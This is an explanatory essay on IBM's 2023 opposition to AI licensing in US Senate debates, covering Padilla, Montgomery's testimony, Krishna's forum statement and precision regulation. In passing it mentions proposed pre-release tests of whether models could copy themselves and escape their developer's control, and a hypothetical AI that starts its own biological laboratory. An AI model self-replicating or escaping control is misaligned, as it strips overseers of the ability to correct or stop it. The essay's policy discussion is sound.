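# Christopher Padilla and IBM's opposition to AI licensing in the US Senate debates of 2023

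## Who spoke for IBM, and what an AI licence would mean

In 2023 the United States Senate considered whether companies should need government permission to build or release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The computing company IBM opposed this and asked for rules on particular uses of AI instead.

### The people

Christopher Padilla, who ran IBM's government affairs at the time, had previously worked in trade policy. Under President George W. Bush he was assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, in the bureau that grants and refuses licences to export sensitive technology, so he had direct experience of one kind of technology licensing. He then became under secretary for international trade and led the International Trade Administration, which helps make trade policy and administers US trade laws. It had more than 2,000 staff, according to FreightWaves'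 *Padilla takes reins at U.S. International Trade Administration*.

Padilla was IBM's vice president for government and regulatory affairs. He led that work for 15 years, with a team in 36 countries, and also managed the company's compliance with trade rules and sanctions, according to Brunswick Group's *Christopher Padilla*. People in such a job present the company's views to legislators and regulators and try to shape rules before they become law. IBM has a long-standing policy against political contributions, so it relies on staff, position papers and the press. Padilla described this approach as "policy, not politics" on the website of IBM's policy department.

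Padilla left IBM in early 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Former IBM, BIS Official Begins New Advising Role* (2025) reported on 20 February that he had announced a move to Brunswick Group, an advisory firm. Mike Harney now holds the IBM post. Harney was chief of staff at the Commerce Department from 2021 to 2023 and later worked for the identity-checking company CLEAR, according to The Conference Board's *Mike Harney*. It is unclear when he started at IBM. He may not have followed Padilla directly, because The Org's *Christina Montgomery*, an entry in an online staff directory, gives the same title to Montgomery, Padilla's colleague.

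Christopher Padilla was not a witness at the hearing on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in May 2023. The Padilla in the Senate record is Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat who sat on the subcommittee. *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the senator among the members who took part.

Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and co-chair of its internal AI ethics board, testified for the company that day. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive, spoke for IBM at a closed Senate forum in September 2023 and again after the president's executive order on AI in October. Montgomery and Krishna made most of IBM's recorded statements against licensing, while Padilla made his case to reporters.

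### What IBM sells

IBM sells AI to other businesses and has little to do with consumers. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, said its AI was typically used to make supply chains more efficient, modernise electricity grids and protect financial networks from fraud. IBM still focuses on business clients. In October IBM (2026) announced tools that give each AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, a verified identity inside a client's systems.

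This makes IBM's position hard to explain by a crude reckoning of its interests, because it opposed a licence and asked for rules on uses. A licence for the most capable general-purpose models, or frontier models, would first affect companies such as OpenAI and Google. Rules on uses would affect banks, insurers and employers, who are IBM's customers, and IBM itself when it builds systems for them.

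IBM's history with open-source software, which anyone may use, change and pass on, partly explains this. IBM was an early supporter of the open-source operating system Linux in the 1990s (O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*), and in 2019 it bought Red Hat, an open-source software company. IBM Research's *How open source paved the way for computing from anywhere* describes Linux and Kubernetes, another open-source system, as the basis of IBM's hybrid cloud business, in which clients move work between their own servers and rented ones. Such a business can charge for making software work even if others wrote it.

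The same logic applies to AI. An open model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are published for anyone to download and modify. If good open models are plentiful, IBM can adapt and run them for clients without owning the best model. In *Open Source Wins*, Cox, IBM's vice president for AI models, compared open AI to the open software that challenged proprietary systems in the 1990s. In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open development. Padilla used the occasion to accuse the other camp of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves.

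Critics have turned that suspicion on the advocates of openness. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a former IBM executive, discussed a paper that calls openness a "rhetorical wand" that companies use in lobbying to strengthen their own positions. IBM has a commercial stake in open models, which is a reason to check its arguments carefully but does not settle whether they are right.

### What a licensing regime is

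The word "licence" has two meanings here. An open-source licence is a set of copyright terms that an author attaches to software. A licensing regime, as the Senate debated it, would require companies to get permission from the government, which could later withdraw it, before building or releasing certain AI models. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed such a regime at the May hearing. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) collects the testimonies and the transcript.

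Such a regime needs a trigger so that ordinary software doesn't require a licence. One candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training starts, so it suits a rule about building models. But computation is only a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as better methods produce the same abilities with less of it. The other candidate is capability, meaning what the model can do in tests, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. This is closer to what worries people, but a developer can only measure it once a model exists, so it suits a rule about release.

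An existing department or a new body could then review the application. Members of the subcommittee suggested an independent agency to oversee AI, according to AI Now Institute's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Urges AI Regulation in Senate Hearing*. The developer would submit test results, a description of how it protects the weights from theft, and perhaps a plan for responding if something goes wrong. The agency would need staff who can tell a good test from a poor one, and the developer would have to wait for them to finish the review.

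The agency can then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, such as limiting access to vetted customers. The power to refuse distinguishes licensing from registration, where a company tells the government what it is doing, and from a duty to test and publish the results. Under either of those, the government gets information but the company decides whether to go ahead.

Withdrawing a licence is harder to enforce when the model is open. A developer that loses its licence can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, thousands of people may hold copies that no order to the developer can recall. An agency that cannot undo a release has good reason to be stricter beforehand. It might refuse to license open frontier models at all, which would be a more serious matter than the paperwork for a company with IBM's business.

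### Precision regulation, 2020

IBM published its alternative on 21 January 2020, nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who directed IBM's in-house policy group, the Policy Lab, wrote the paper, *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Precision regulation is IBM's name for rules that govern particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology itself. The company has also applied the phrase to other subjects, including facial recognition and, in 2022, business models that depend on consumer data.

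Hagemann and Leclerc's scheme separates "providers", who contribute research, tools and programming interfaces, from "owners", who train, control or operate the models in commercial use. A company can be both. Providers and owners must each first assess how much harm the system could do, based on its intended use, who the end user is, how heavily that person relies on the system and how much of the process runs without a human. A low-risk use needs only a cursory look. For a high-risk use, one that can seriously affect people, the company must make a detailed assessment, document it so that an auditor can check it, and keep it for a minimum period.

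The company should also put a named official in charge of AI ethics, tell people what the system is for, be able to explain any decision with significant consequences for a person, and test for bias before and after the system goes into use. It would not have to disclose source code or trade secrets.

Under this scheme, a company makes the assessment itself and never asks the government for permission. Much of the 2020 version was also softer than the word "regulation" suggests. Hagemann and Leclerc wrote that governments could achieve their aims on bias testing through agreed standards and best practices, without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". They proposed giving some protection from liability to companies that adopted such standards voluntarily. By May 2023 IBM's position was firmer, and Montgomery asked Congress to require impact assessments for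 higher-risk uses, meaning documented tests of how a system performs and whom it may harm.

Padilla presented the 2020 proposals to the press and explained the strategy behind them. He told Brody and Carville (2020), in *The next frontier in tech policy*, that "if we take a just-say-no approach, or we just wait", governments would be more likely to react to some event with "prescriptive, top-down regulation". He added that complying with standards could become a selling point and might lower a company's legal liability. Brody and Carville described the aim as rules stricter than industry would write alone but less strict than governments might impose.

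IBM had company. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also called for AI regulation that week, as CIO Dive reported.

IBM had already held its position for three years when OpenAI called for licences in 2023, so it did not invent the position in response. But by Padilla's own account, the 2020 paper was meant to head off heavier rules, so its age does not prove that IBM was disinterested. Hagemann and Leclerc also did not consider licences for frontier models. They were writing about systems with an intended use, such as scoring mortgage applicants, and in 2023 IBM had to stretch the idea to cover models that can be put to almost any use.

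### One model, a restaurant and a loan

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model large enough to need a licence and sells access to it. One customer uses the model to build an app that suggests restaurants, and another, a bank, uses it to read loan applications and recommend which ones to reject. Montgomery drew a similar contrast in her testimony. The table shows who would have to do what, using the 2023 version of precision regulation.

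| Stage | Licensing regime | Precision regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | If the rule covers building, the developer applies for permission and the agency may refuse | No permission needed |
| Before release | The developer submits test results; the agency grants, refuses or sets conditions | The developer discloses technical information about the model and its training data |
| The restaurant app opens | No new duty | The app's maker judges the risk to be low and tells users that they are dealing with AI |
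| The bank starts screening loans | No new duty | The bank completes an impact assessment, tests for bias and prepares to explain its decisions |
| In use | The agency can withdraw the licence, and the developer must then stop supplying the model | The bank keeps monitoring and retesting |

Existing law applies to the bank in both columns. American lenders may not discriminate by race or sex, whether a clerk or a program makes the recommendation, and Hagemann and Leclerc wanted to keep that rule.

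The 2020 scheme fits the bank's position badly. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted organisations to keep audit trails of their training data so that they could explain decisions, but this bank did not train the model and has probably never seen the data. The developer has seen the data but knows nothing about the bank's applicants. Montgomery's request that developers disclose how they built a model and what data they used partly addresses this problem, but how much it helps depends on whether a bank's compliance staff can use the information.

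If the model marked down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, a licensing agency that had tested it for help with weapons or cyberattacks would very likely have missed the fault, which only shows up when someone gives the model loan applications. The bank's bias test is the right way to find it, so IBM's approach works better in this case.

A third customer might instead discover that the model is good at breaking into computer networks. The restaurant app and the bank would still have met every duty in the right-hand column, and the developer would have published its technical information. But nobody would have had to establish whether the model was safe before releasing it, and the intruder would not file an impact assessment. A licence review would at least give someone a chance to find the problem and refuse the licence, although a weak agency could miss it.

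A legislature could adopt both approaches, requiring a licence for a handful of developers and placing duties on thousands of banks, landlords and employers. So even if rules on high-risk uses are worth having, IBM could defeat licensing only by showing that adding a licence would improve safety too little to justify the burden, or would do harm of its own.

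## The May 2023 Senate hearing

Montgomery defended IBM's alternative in public on 16 May 2023, before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The other two witnesses, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Gary Marcus, both wanted a new agency. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies and now criticised the industry.

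The senators were inclined to regulate AI. Congress had largely left social media unregulated, and Section 230, a 1996 provision, shielded online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Several members called this a mistake they did not want to repeat. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

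### Three proposals

The witnesses disagreed about what should bring a rule into play, and about who should enforce it.

| | Altman | Marcus | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model's capabilities, or the computing power used to train it | Release to a very large public, such as 100 million people | A high-risk use |
| The company's duty | Pass safety tests and independent audits to get a licence | Persuade outside experts that the benefits outweigh the harms | Assess the impact, test for bias and attest to having done so |
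| Enforcer | A new agency that can take the licence away | A new agency that can recall products | Existing regulators |
| Lighter treatment for | Smaller companies, open-source developers, researchers | Small research releases | Low-risk uses |

Altman gave the fullest version of his plan to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who had asked each witness for two or three specific rules. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Models would have to pass set tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control. Outside experts would audit the results.

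Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where Altman would draw the line for requiring a license. Altman said a threshold of computing power would be easiest, but he preferred one based on capabilities and offered two examples off the cuff: influencing what people believe or do, and helping to create new biological agents. The influence test would have been awkward because it might have covered models already on sale. Marcus had earlier told the subcommittee about research in which opinionated chatbots shifted their users' views.

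Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the licence was for models approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and not for what current models could do. In his written answers of 22 June, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), he supported licences for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models" and compared them to licences in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He left open how to define the models and how to spare small firms. Licensing on these terms would probably not have covered OpenAI's existing products. When Altman next testified in Congress, in May 2025, he warned senators against ill-considered rules that would slow down American AI (Fortune, 2025).

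Marcus cared more about how many people a product would reach. He wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. A company would have to make a safety case, a documented argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists could demand more data before a wide release. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) thought simple registration would be enough for small research releases. He also wanted a cabinet-level body to monitor products after release. His scheme would catch a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to millions, which Altman's thresholds might miss, but it would do less about a model that a few hundred people could use to design a pathogen.

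Montgomery proposed that Congress apply different rules to different risks, define which uses count as high-risk, make companies tell people when they are dealing with AI, and require impact assessments for the higher-risk uses. In her written testimony, she compared AI to a wrench, which can help to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane. The rules for desks and aeroplanes depend on what people use them for and have little to do with the wrench. Much of this came from IBM's 2020 policy paper. She wrote that generative AI was no reason to depart from it, and that regulating AI apart from its applications would be "a serious error".

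The comparison works for much software, but less well for tools that can do serious damage whoever uses them, some of which the law restricts directly. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, brought up nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. Altman wanted a threshold for licensing because how dangerous AI is depends on the model.

Montgomery also opposed a pause. An open letter that spring had called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. She wrote that the country did not need one, because "these systems are within our control today". When Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked her about it, she said more mildly that she was not sure how practical a pause would be. Altman and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, also rejected the idea. Marcus,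 who had signed the letter, conceded that a pause was unrealistic.

### Montgomery under questioning

Graham asked the witnesses in turn whether they wanted an agency for AI. Altman and Marcus agreed at once. Montgomery said she "would have some nuances" and wanted to build on what already existed. Graham pressed her on whether there should be an agency, and she answered, "I don't think so." He then asked whether companies should need a licence to produce AI tools, and she said, "Some of them, potentially, yes."

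IBM's witness had begun to add that Congress must first define the risks when Graham cut in, so the transcript does not show which tools she meant. She may have been thinking of tools built for a high-risk use. That would fit precision regulation, since a government can license a diagnostic device without licensing the model inside it. Or she may just have been conceding the point to an impatient senator. Either way, she did not rule out licences that day, so it would be incomplete to describe her as a flat opponent of them.

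Montgomery made a more damaging admission to Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. She had told him that existing regulators could already act in their own fields and that Congress should not slow down action on present risks. There was some evidence for this. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Federal Trade Commission was already issuing guidance on AI and that its chair, Lina Khan, had promised to "vigorously enforce" the commission's statutes. Coons replied that the existing bodies were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed, saying "Absolutely" and then "Correct." Her admission weakens the argument that relying on existing regulators would be faster, because IBM's plan would also need new laws and funding from Congress.

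Kennedy had trouble getting Montgomery to propose any rule. She began with transparency, and he interrupted to ask what she meant by it, who would govern and which rules she had in mind. She pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which would ban some uses, and said that Congress needed to define the highest-risk uses, but she didn't name one in that exchange. Her written testimony gave law enforcement investigations and credit applications as examples, and she later told Blumenthal that misinformation was a hugely important area.

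Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat whose parents had both worked for IBM, compared AI to the car, which several federal agencies regulate. He asked IBM's Christina Montgomery whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency specific to AI that could do monitoring. She replied, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." When he asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency, she reworded the question, saying Congress should have the skills and resources "to impose regulatory requirements on the uses of the technology", and then said yes again.

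This is hard to reconcile with what she had told Graham. The rewording suggests that she was agreeing to more expertise but not to a new regulator. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who had sat through the whole hearing, seems to have understood it that way, because he still counted two of the three witnesses in favour of an agency.

Welch then asked what could go wrong with an agency. Marcus named regulatory capture, with rules so burdensome that only the big companies could comply, and Hawley later remarked that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch. Montgomery said the danger was failing to hold companies accountable for the harm they were already causing, "agency or no agency". She did not use the regulatory capture argument, which IBM took up later in the year.

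### Hirono's objection

Hirono identified the main weakness in IBM's position, which was that someone can ask the same general-purpose model for a funny joke and then for something like an election fraud. She said Montgomery's approach was like the EU's in looking at what people use AI for, and she did not see how a rule on uses would distinguish the two requests. She thought Congress would need to do "a heck of a lot more" than look at uses. Her time ran out before Montgomery could reply.

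She also had doubts about licensing. She could not picture a scheme that would cover such a vast tool, and she pointed out to Altman that Congress could require labels on AI-generated pictures without licensing anyone.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had already described a case of this kind. She and her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and it produced one that directed voters to "1234 Elm Street", an address she called completely fake. The tweet came from a general chatbot that no company had chosen to deploy in an election.

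IBM answered that risk arises where AI affects people. Montgomery had told Durbin that government should regulate AI "at the point of risk", where technology meets society, and she repeated the idea to Senator Alex Padilla right after Hirono's turn. IBM had also written a guide for policymakers to foundation models, general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. In *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, which introduced the guide, Montgomery, Rossi and New recommended risk-based rules that focus on deployers, the companies that put AI systems to use.

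This argument contains a sound idea, as the example of the bank's bias test showed. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) makes the more general point that not every risk of a foundation model matters to every use, so a company should work out which risks apply before it tests a candidate model for them. This approach suits a bank, but it assumes someone who has a use in mind and is willing to write it down, which Hirono's fraudster would not be.

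A defender of IBM could reply that whoever runs a chatbot is also a deployer. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public, so Congress could class public chatbots as a high-risk use and require OpenAI to test ChatGPT for election fraud and monitor it for abuse. This would help. Altman told Klobuchar that OpenAI could detect a user generating many such tweets, even if a single one was acceptable. But a chatbot that will attempt almost anything hardly counts as a specific use, and a rule for it would in effect regulate the technology. The rule would also fail with an open model, because a fraudster could run a private copy and be its only deployer.

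So Hirono was right that rules on uses leave a gap, but a licence would not necessarily fill it. Any model that writes fluent English can write a false tweet about a polling place, and an agency that refused licences on that ground would have to refuse nearly all of them. Compulsory duties on developers fit her example better. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, written by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, and published in Tech Policy Press, argued for mandatory standards for developers of general-purpose models, with evaluation procedures, criteria for unacceptable risk, and regulators with the resources to enforce them. The case for a licence is stronger when a model could help someone make a new pathogen, because a single misuse could be catastrophic and punishing the user afterwards would come too late.

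### IBM firms up its position

A week after the hearing, Montgomery took a harder line in an opinion article for The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*. She wrote that a stand-alone regulator "would not fulfill its intended purpose" and that Congress should concentrate on "making every agency an AI agency". She argued that the Federal Railroad Administration understands railways and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration understands cars, so each should handle AI in its own field. In her view, a new body would lack this knowledge, take years to set up and add to the existing overlaps in authority.

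She proposed an AI Center of Competence to advise the agencies and keep them up to date, but not to regulate. It would sit under either the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, or the White House science office. She also asked for a national privacy or AI law that would require companies to disclose when they used AI in consequential decisions about people, and to give basic information about how they had trained the model and how it performed in bias tests.

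On the day of the hearing, policy analyst Hodan Omaar took the same position as IBM in the Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (2023), arguing that regulators need industry-specific knowledge and that one agency for all AI makes as little sense as one agency for all human decisions.

This is a good argument against putting all AI under one regulator, but Altman had not proposed that. His agency would have licensed a few very capable models and left trains to the railway inspectors. Montgomery's article did not discuss licences, and her examples were of AI with a known use. A railway regulator has no reason to check whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a weapon, and her advisory centre would have had no power to stop the release of such a model. In Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*,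 a Brookings Institution writer partly agreed with IBM's side, arguing that Congress should make new powers for existing regulators a top priority, perhaps including access to training data and to the model itself, but that these powers would not be enough.

Montgomery also warned that a new regulator would face the same budget and resource constraints as existing regulators. Her own plan relied on those regulators, and she asked Congress to give them resources to build AI expertise. But dozens of agencies competing for the same specialists might find them harder to hire than one agency would.

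In her written answers to the senators on 5 June, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) repeated her points about risk, disclosure and impact assessments, and asked for a federal law that would override state laws on similar concerns. She wanted the rules enforced by regulators with technical expertise "rather than through a private right of action", which would let individuals sue over breaches. She also saw no need for a new liability framework, because the common law, which judges develop case by case, would settle most of the questions.

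Montgomery had sounded different on private lawsuits at the hearing than in IBM's later written answer. Hawley had suggested letting anyone harmed by generative AI sue the company. Blumenthal then told Montgomery that the duty of care she had proposed "fits the idea of a private right of action", and she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." She may have meant only that companies owe a duty of care, since she immediately added that a company that discriminates in granting credit is responsible whether or not it used AI. The written answer is the better guide to IBM's policy because the company had time to consider it.

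Montgomery opposed extending Section 230's protection to AI, and people could still have brought ordinary negligence claims. But much of the common law is state law, so a broadly worded federal override might have blocked some of the lawsuits she was relying on. Krishna, IBM's chief executive, also pressed the subject of liability that September. Altman and Marcus both wanted a new framework. In his written answers, Altman proposed dividing responsibility among AI services, the companies that build on them and users, according to what each controls.

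Under IBM's terms, a loan applicant could not have sued a bank for skipping its impact assessment. She would have had to wait for a regulator to act, and Montgomery had agreed with Coons that the regulators lacked resources and powers.

Parts of Montgomery's written answers leave more room for rules on developers. She wrote that rules should fall on "those entities that are best equipped to remediate problems", and she asked for ways to find harms that existing regulators could not address. In Hirono's example, the developer may well be the best equipped, because it can train the model to refuse and, if it runs the model itself, watch for abuse. But when Durbin asked about protecting children, Montgomery wanted rules aimed at the companies deploying AI systems that interact with individuals. She did not propose anywhere in the answers that a developer should have to show a model is safe before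 releasing it.

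## The September forum and the argument that licences protect large companies

On 8 September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the May hearing, published a framework for an AI law. They proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. People would also be able to sue AI companies over harm.

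The two senators' proposal was broader than Altman's plan because it covered GPT-4, which was already on sale, whereas he had wanted licences for future models. It also required licences for high-risk uses, where IBM wanted companies to assess themselves.

Lindsey Graham, who had pressed Montgomery about licences in May, had already introduced a bill with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on 27 July. One title of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) deals with licences for the operators of "dominant platforms". Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, explained that only companies above a certain size, measured by monthly users and sales, would need one. The definition covers social networks, online shops and probably chatbots. Each year three top executives would have to certify that the company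 was obeying the law's other rules, and a licensing office could revoke the licence for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct". Smaller for-profit companies would still owe users a duty of care.

Unlike the licensing regime Altman had in mind, this one would not have required anyone to approve a model before its release. It also seems unlikely that it would have protected large companies. Only they would have needed the licence, and Lenhart thought the bill might force Google, Amazon and Microsoft to spin off their cloud businesses.

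Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, supported licensing. Its president, Brad Smith, had proposed licences in May for highly capable models and for the large data centres that run them. On 12 September he spoke in favour of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework before the two senators' subcommittee. The next day Krishna joined the heads of several rival companies at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum.

### Krishna's case against a licence

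Schumer, the Senate majority leader, planned nine of these closed meetings because he thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. One idea was to let senators ask basic questions without looking ignorant, according to Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* (2023), and Krishna called himself an "extreme believer" in Schumer's approach. But the senators could not ask questions at the first forum. Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023) reports that more than 65 of them came to hear 22 guests, about 60 per cent of whom were well-known figures from technology companies. Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent".

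Krishna also made IBM's case in a written statement that news outlets reprinted. He asked Congress to regulate the risks of AI and not its algorithms, to hold both creators and deployers accountable, and to support open innovation. On the last point, he wrote, "We should not create a licensing regime for AI." He argued that a licence would raise costs, put smaller companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and "cement the market power of a few players". Montgomery had told Graham in May that some AI tools might need a licence, but Krishna made no such exception.

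The statement is good evidence of IBM's policy that autumn, but it is not a record of what Krishna told the senators. The text has no date and no reference to the forum, and IBM seems to have used it widely. Inquirer Business, in the Philippines, published a version without the passage on Section 230, titled *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*.

Less is known about the discussion in the room. In remarks afterwards, which Senate Democrats published, Schumer said he had asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone had raised a hand. The guests disagreed about how to do it. Miller reported that some wanted a new agency and others wanted to use existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Altman and Montgomery had disagreed about the same question in May, but Miller did not report what Krishna said about licences.

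Krishna's main precedent was the chip industry. He wrote that the United States had never licensed the invention of new chips and instead regulated when, where and how people used them. He was right about invention, but the government does require licences to export some chips. Since October 2022 it had used technical performance to help decide which advanced chips needed an export licence, much as Altman wanted to do with models. The precedent therefore supports Krishna's case against requiring a licence to build a model, but it is less useful against requiring one to release a model, especially if release means publishing the weights for anyone in the world to download.

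IBM opposed giving the government the power to refuse a licence, but it did not object to testing as such. The day before the forum, the White House announced that IBM and seven other companies had made voluntary commitments, including thorough testing of AI systems before release.

Montgomery explained part of IBM's worry in TheStreet's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors* (2023). "You can't just have the rules being written by a handful of companies", she said, and she wanted everyone to be included. IBM had just held one of the 22 seats at the September forum, the most prominent AI meeting of the year, but nobody from the company appears on Miller's attendance lists for the other eight forums.

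### Would IBM accept liability instead?

Krishna's request for accountability seems at first to contradict Montgomery's written statement to the Senate in June that Congress did not need to create a new liability framework for AI. In *IBM CEO*, an interview with Politico that October, Krishna said Washington should hold developers liable for flaws that cause real-world harm, and deployers liable when their use of AI causes problems. He said "two thousand years of economic history" had shown that legal liability makes people more accountable.

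The two positions are compatible if Krishna only meant that Congress should not give AI companies immunity. His written statement mostly supports this reading. He warned against another broad shield that would apply "irrespective of reasonable care", and "reasonable care" sounds like ordinary negligence law, under which a careless company pays damages. He also gave the example of an employer who cannot escape a discrimination charge by blaming an AI system, which is already the law. But he wrote that legislation should consider the different roles of creators and deployers and hold them accountable, which goes further than Montgomery's suggestion to leave the matter to judges.

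He did not tell Politico how lawmakers should enforce this. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed private lawsuits, which IBM had opposed in June as a way to enforce new AI rules. Without such lawsuits or a new liability framework, Krishna was mostly asking Congress to leave existing liability in place. Even that was more liability than some others wanted. At the sixth forum, in November, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation asked Congress to amend Section 230, partly out of concern that liability would "chill innovation", Miller reported. The think tank runs the Center for Data Innovation, which had sided with IBM in May against a single AI regulator.

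Liability would also have suited IBM better than some of its competitors. Krishna admitted that IBM would face legal risk, but said the risk was smaller because IBM mainly builds models for companies, which have their own financial reasons to obey the law. By contrast, all sorts of people use ChatGPT or Meta's Llama 2. In late September IBM had promised legal cover to business customers accused of unintentionally infringing copyright with its generative AI. A start-up would struggle to match that promise, so liability can favour large companies too.

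Liability also cannot fully replace a licence. The threat of a lawsuit gives a bank good reason to check its lending model for bias, but it deters developers less if the damage could exceed everything they own, or if nobody can prove which model an attacker used.

### Padilla and the AI Alliance

On 5 December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with about 50 founding members, including chipmakers, universities and AI start-ups. (Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* dates the announcement to 29 November, but Fortune (2023) and the Associated Press reported the launch on 5 December.) The members planned to support open models, develop tests and standards for AI, and produce educational material on precision regulation.

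That day the Associated Press published Padilla's best-known comment on the subject. He told O'Brien that the other side was using "a classic regulatory capture approach of trying to raise fears about open-source innovation". He called this "the Microsoft model for decades", saying Microsoft had always opposed open-source programs that could compete with Windows or Office.

Padilla was talking about open models and did not mention licences. He does not seem to have spoken publicly about AI licensing. IBM connected the two subjects the same day in a post by Joshua New of its Policy Lab, *Why We Must Protect an Open Innovation Ecosystem for AI*. In a passage that Futurum Group reproduced, New listed "creating an AI licensing regime" among the proposals that would constrain open innovation. Padilla's remark supports IBM's case against licences only if a licence would have held back open models.

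Padilla's comparison with Microsoft was historically fair but incomplete as an account of 2023. Microsoft had been offering Meta's open model Llama 2 to its cloud customers since July. Smith's proposal to license data centres, however, is better evidence for Padilla's charge than anything Microsoft once did to protect Windows. Microsoft was already one of the biggest sellers in the market that the proposal would have regulated, and a new competitor would have needed a licence to enter it.

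Padilla also had some support from the other camp. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said in April that there were "near-term and commercial incentives against open source". But he also gave a safety reason, imagining an AI system that had learned to start its own biological laboratory. Someone can have a financial reason to give a warning and still believe it, so we can't judge from Padilla's charge whether the warning is right.

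### The eighth forum

The day after Padilla's comment appeared, Schumer's eighth forum covered catastrophic risks. The guests discussed whether alarm about AI came from real fear or from motives such as regulatory capture. According to attendees who spoke to Miller, the group quickly dismissed the regulatory capture explanation.

This account is weak evidence against IBM. There is no public transcript, Miller did not name the attendees who gave the account, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic attended. As Miller described it, the theory also combined two claims, that regulation could stifle innovation and that companies like OpenAI wanted to keep others out of the business. The guests may have rejected the second without thinking much about the first. A licence could protect large companies even if everyone who supported it was sincere.

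Schumer asked each guest how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Miller that the guests who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter, including employees of AI companies and investors in them. If he was right, money was at least as likely to make someone dismiss the danger as to exaggerate it, which is a stronger objection to the theory.

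IBM had its own financial interests, and not only in open models. Its preferred rules would have let companies assess themselves and kept private individuals from suing over breaches. Weak rules, like strict ones, can be a form of regulatory capture.

### Would a licence protect large companies?

Krishna's argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives, starts with the cost of complying, much of which is the same for large and small companies. If testing, security work and lawyers for one licence application cost $5 million, a start-up that has raised $20 million would have to spend a quarter of its money, while the expense would be negligible for Google. A long wait for approval also does more harm to a start-up with one product, because it has nothing else to sell in the meantime. Some start-ups would give up or sell themselves to a larger company, leaving fewer competitors in the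 market.

Altman had already proposed in May to spare small companies and license only the most capable models. This removes much of the problem. If training such a model costs $100 million, a $5 million application adds 5 per cent, and anyone who can raise $100 million can probably raise another $5 million. A start-up with $20 million would be building a smaller model and would not need a licence.

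But if the exemption depends on company size, as in the Warren–Graham bill, a small laboratory could release a very dangerous model without a licence. If it depends on what the model can do, that laboratory needs a licence, and Krishna's objection applies. More small developers would then need licences over time, because better methods and cheaper computing let them build models that only the largest companies could once afford. A legislature could reduce the problem by paying for the tests or basing fees on revenue, but it could not guarantee both that every dangerous model needs a licence and that every small company is exempt.

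Lenhart pointed out that approval schemes based on risk can also be a barrier to new entrants, a complaint critics often make. IBM's impact assessments are lighter because no official has to approve them. Even so, a large bank can spread the cost of its compliance department over far more loans than a small lender can.

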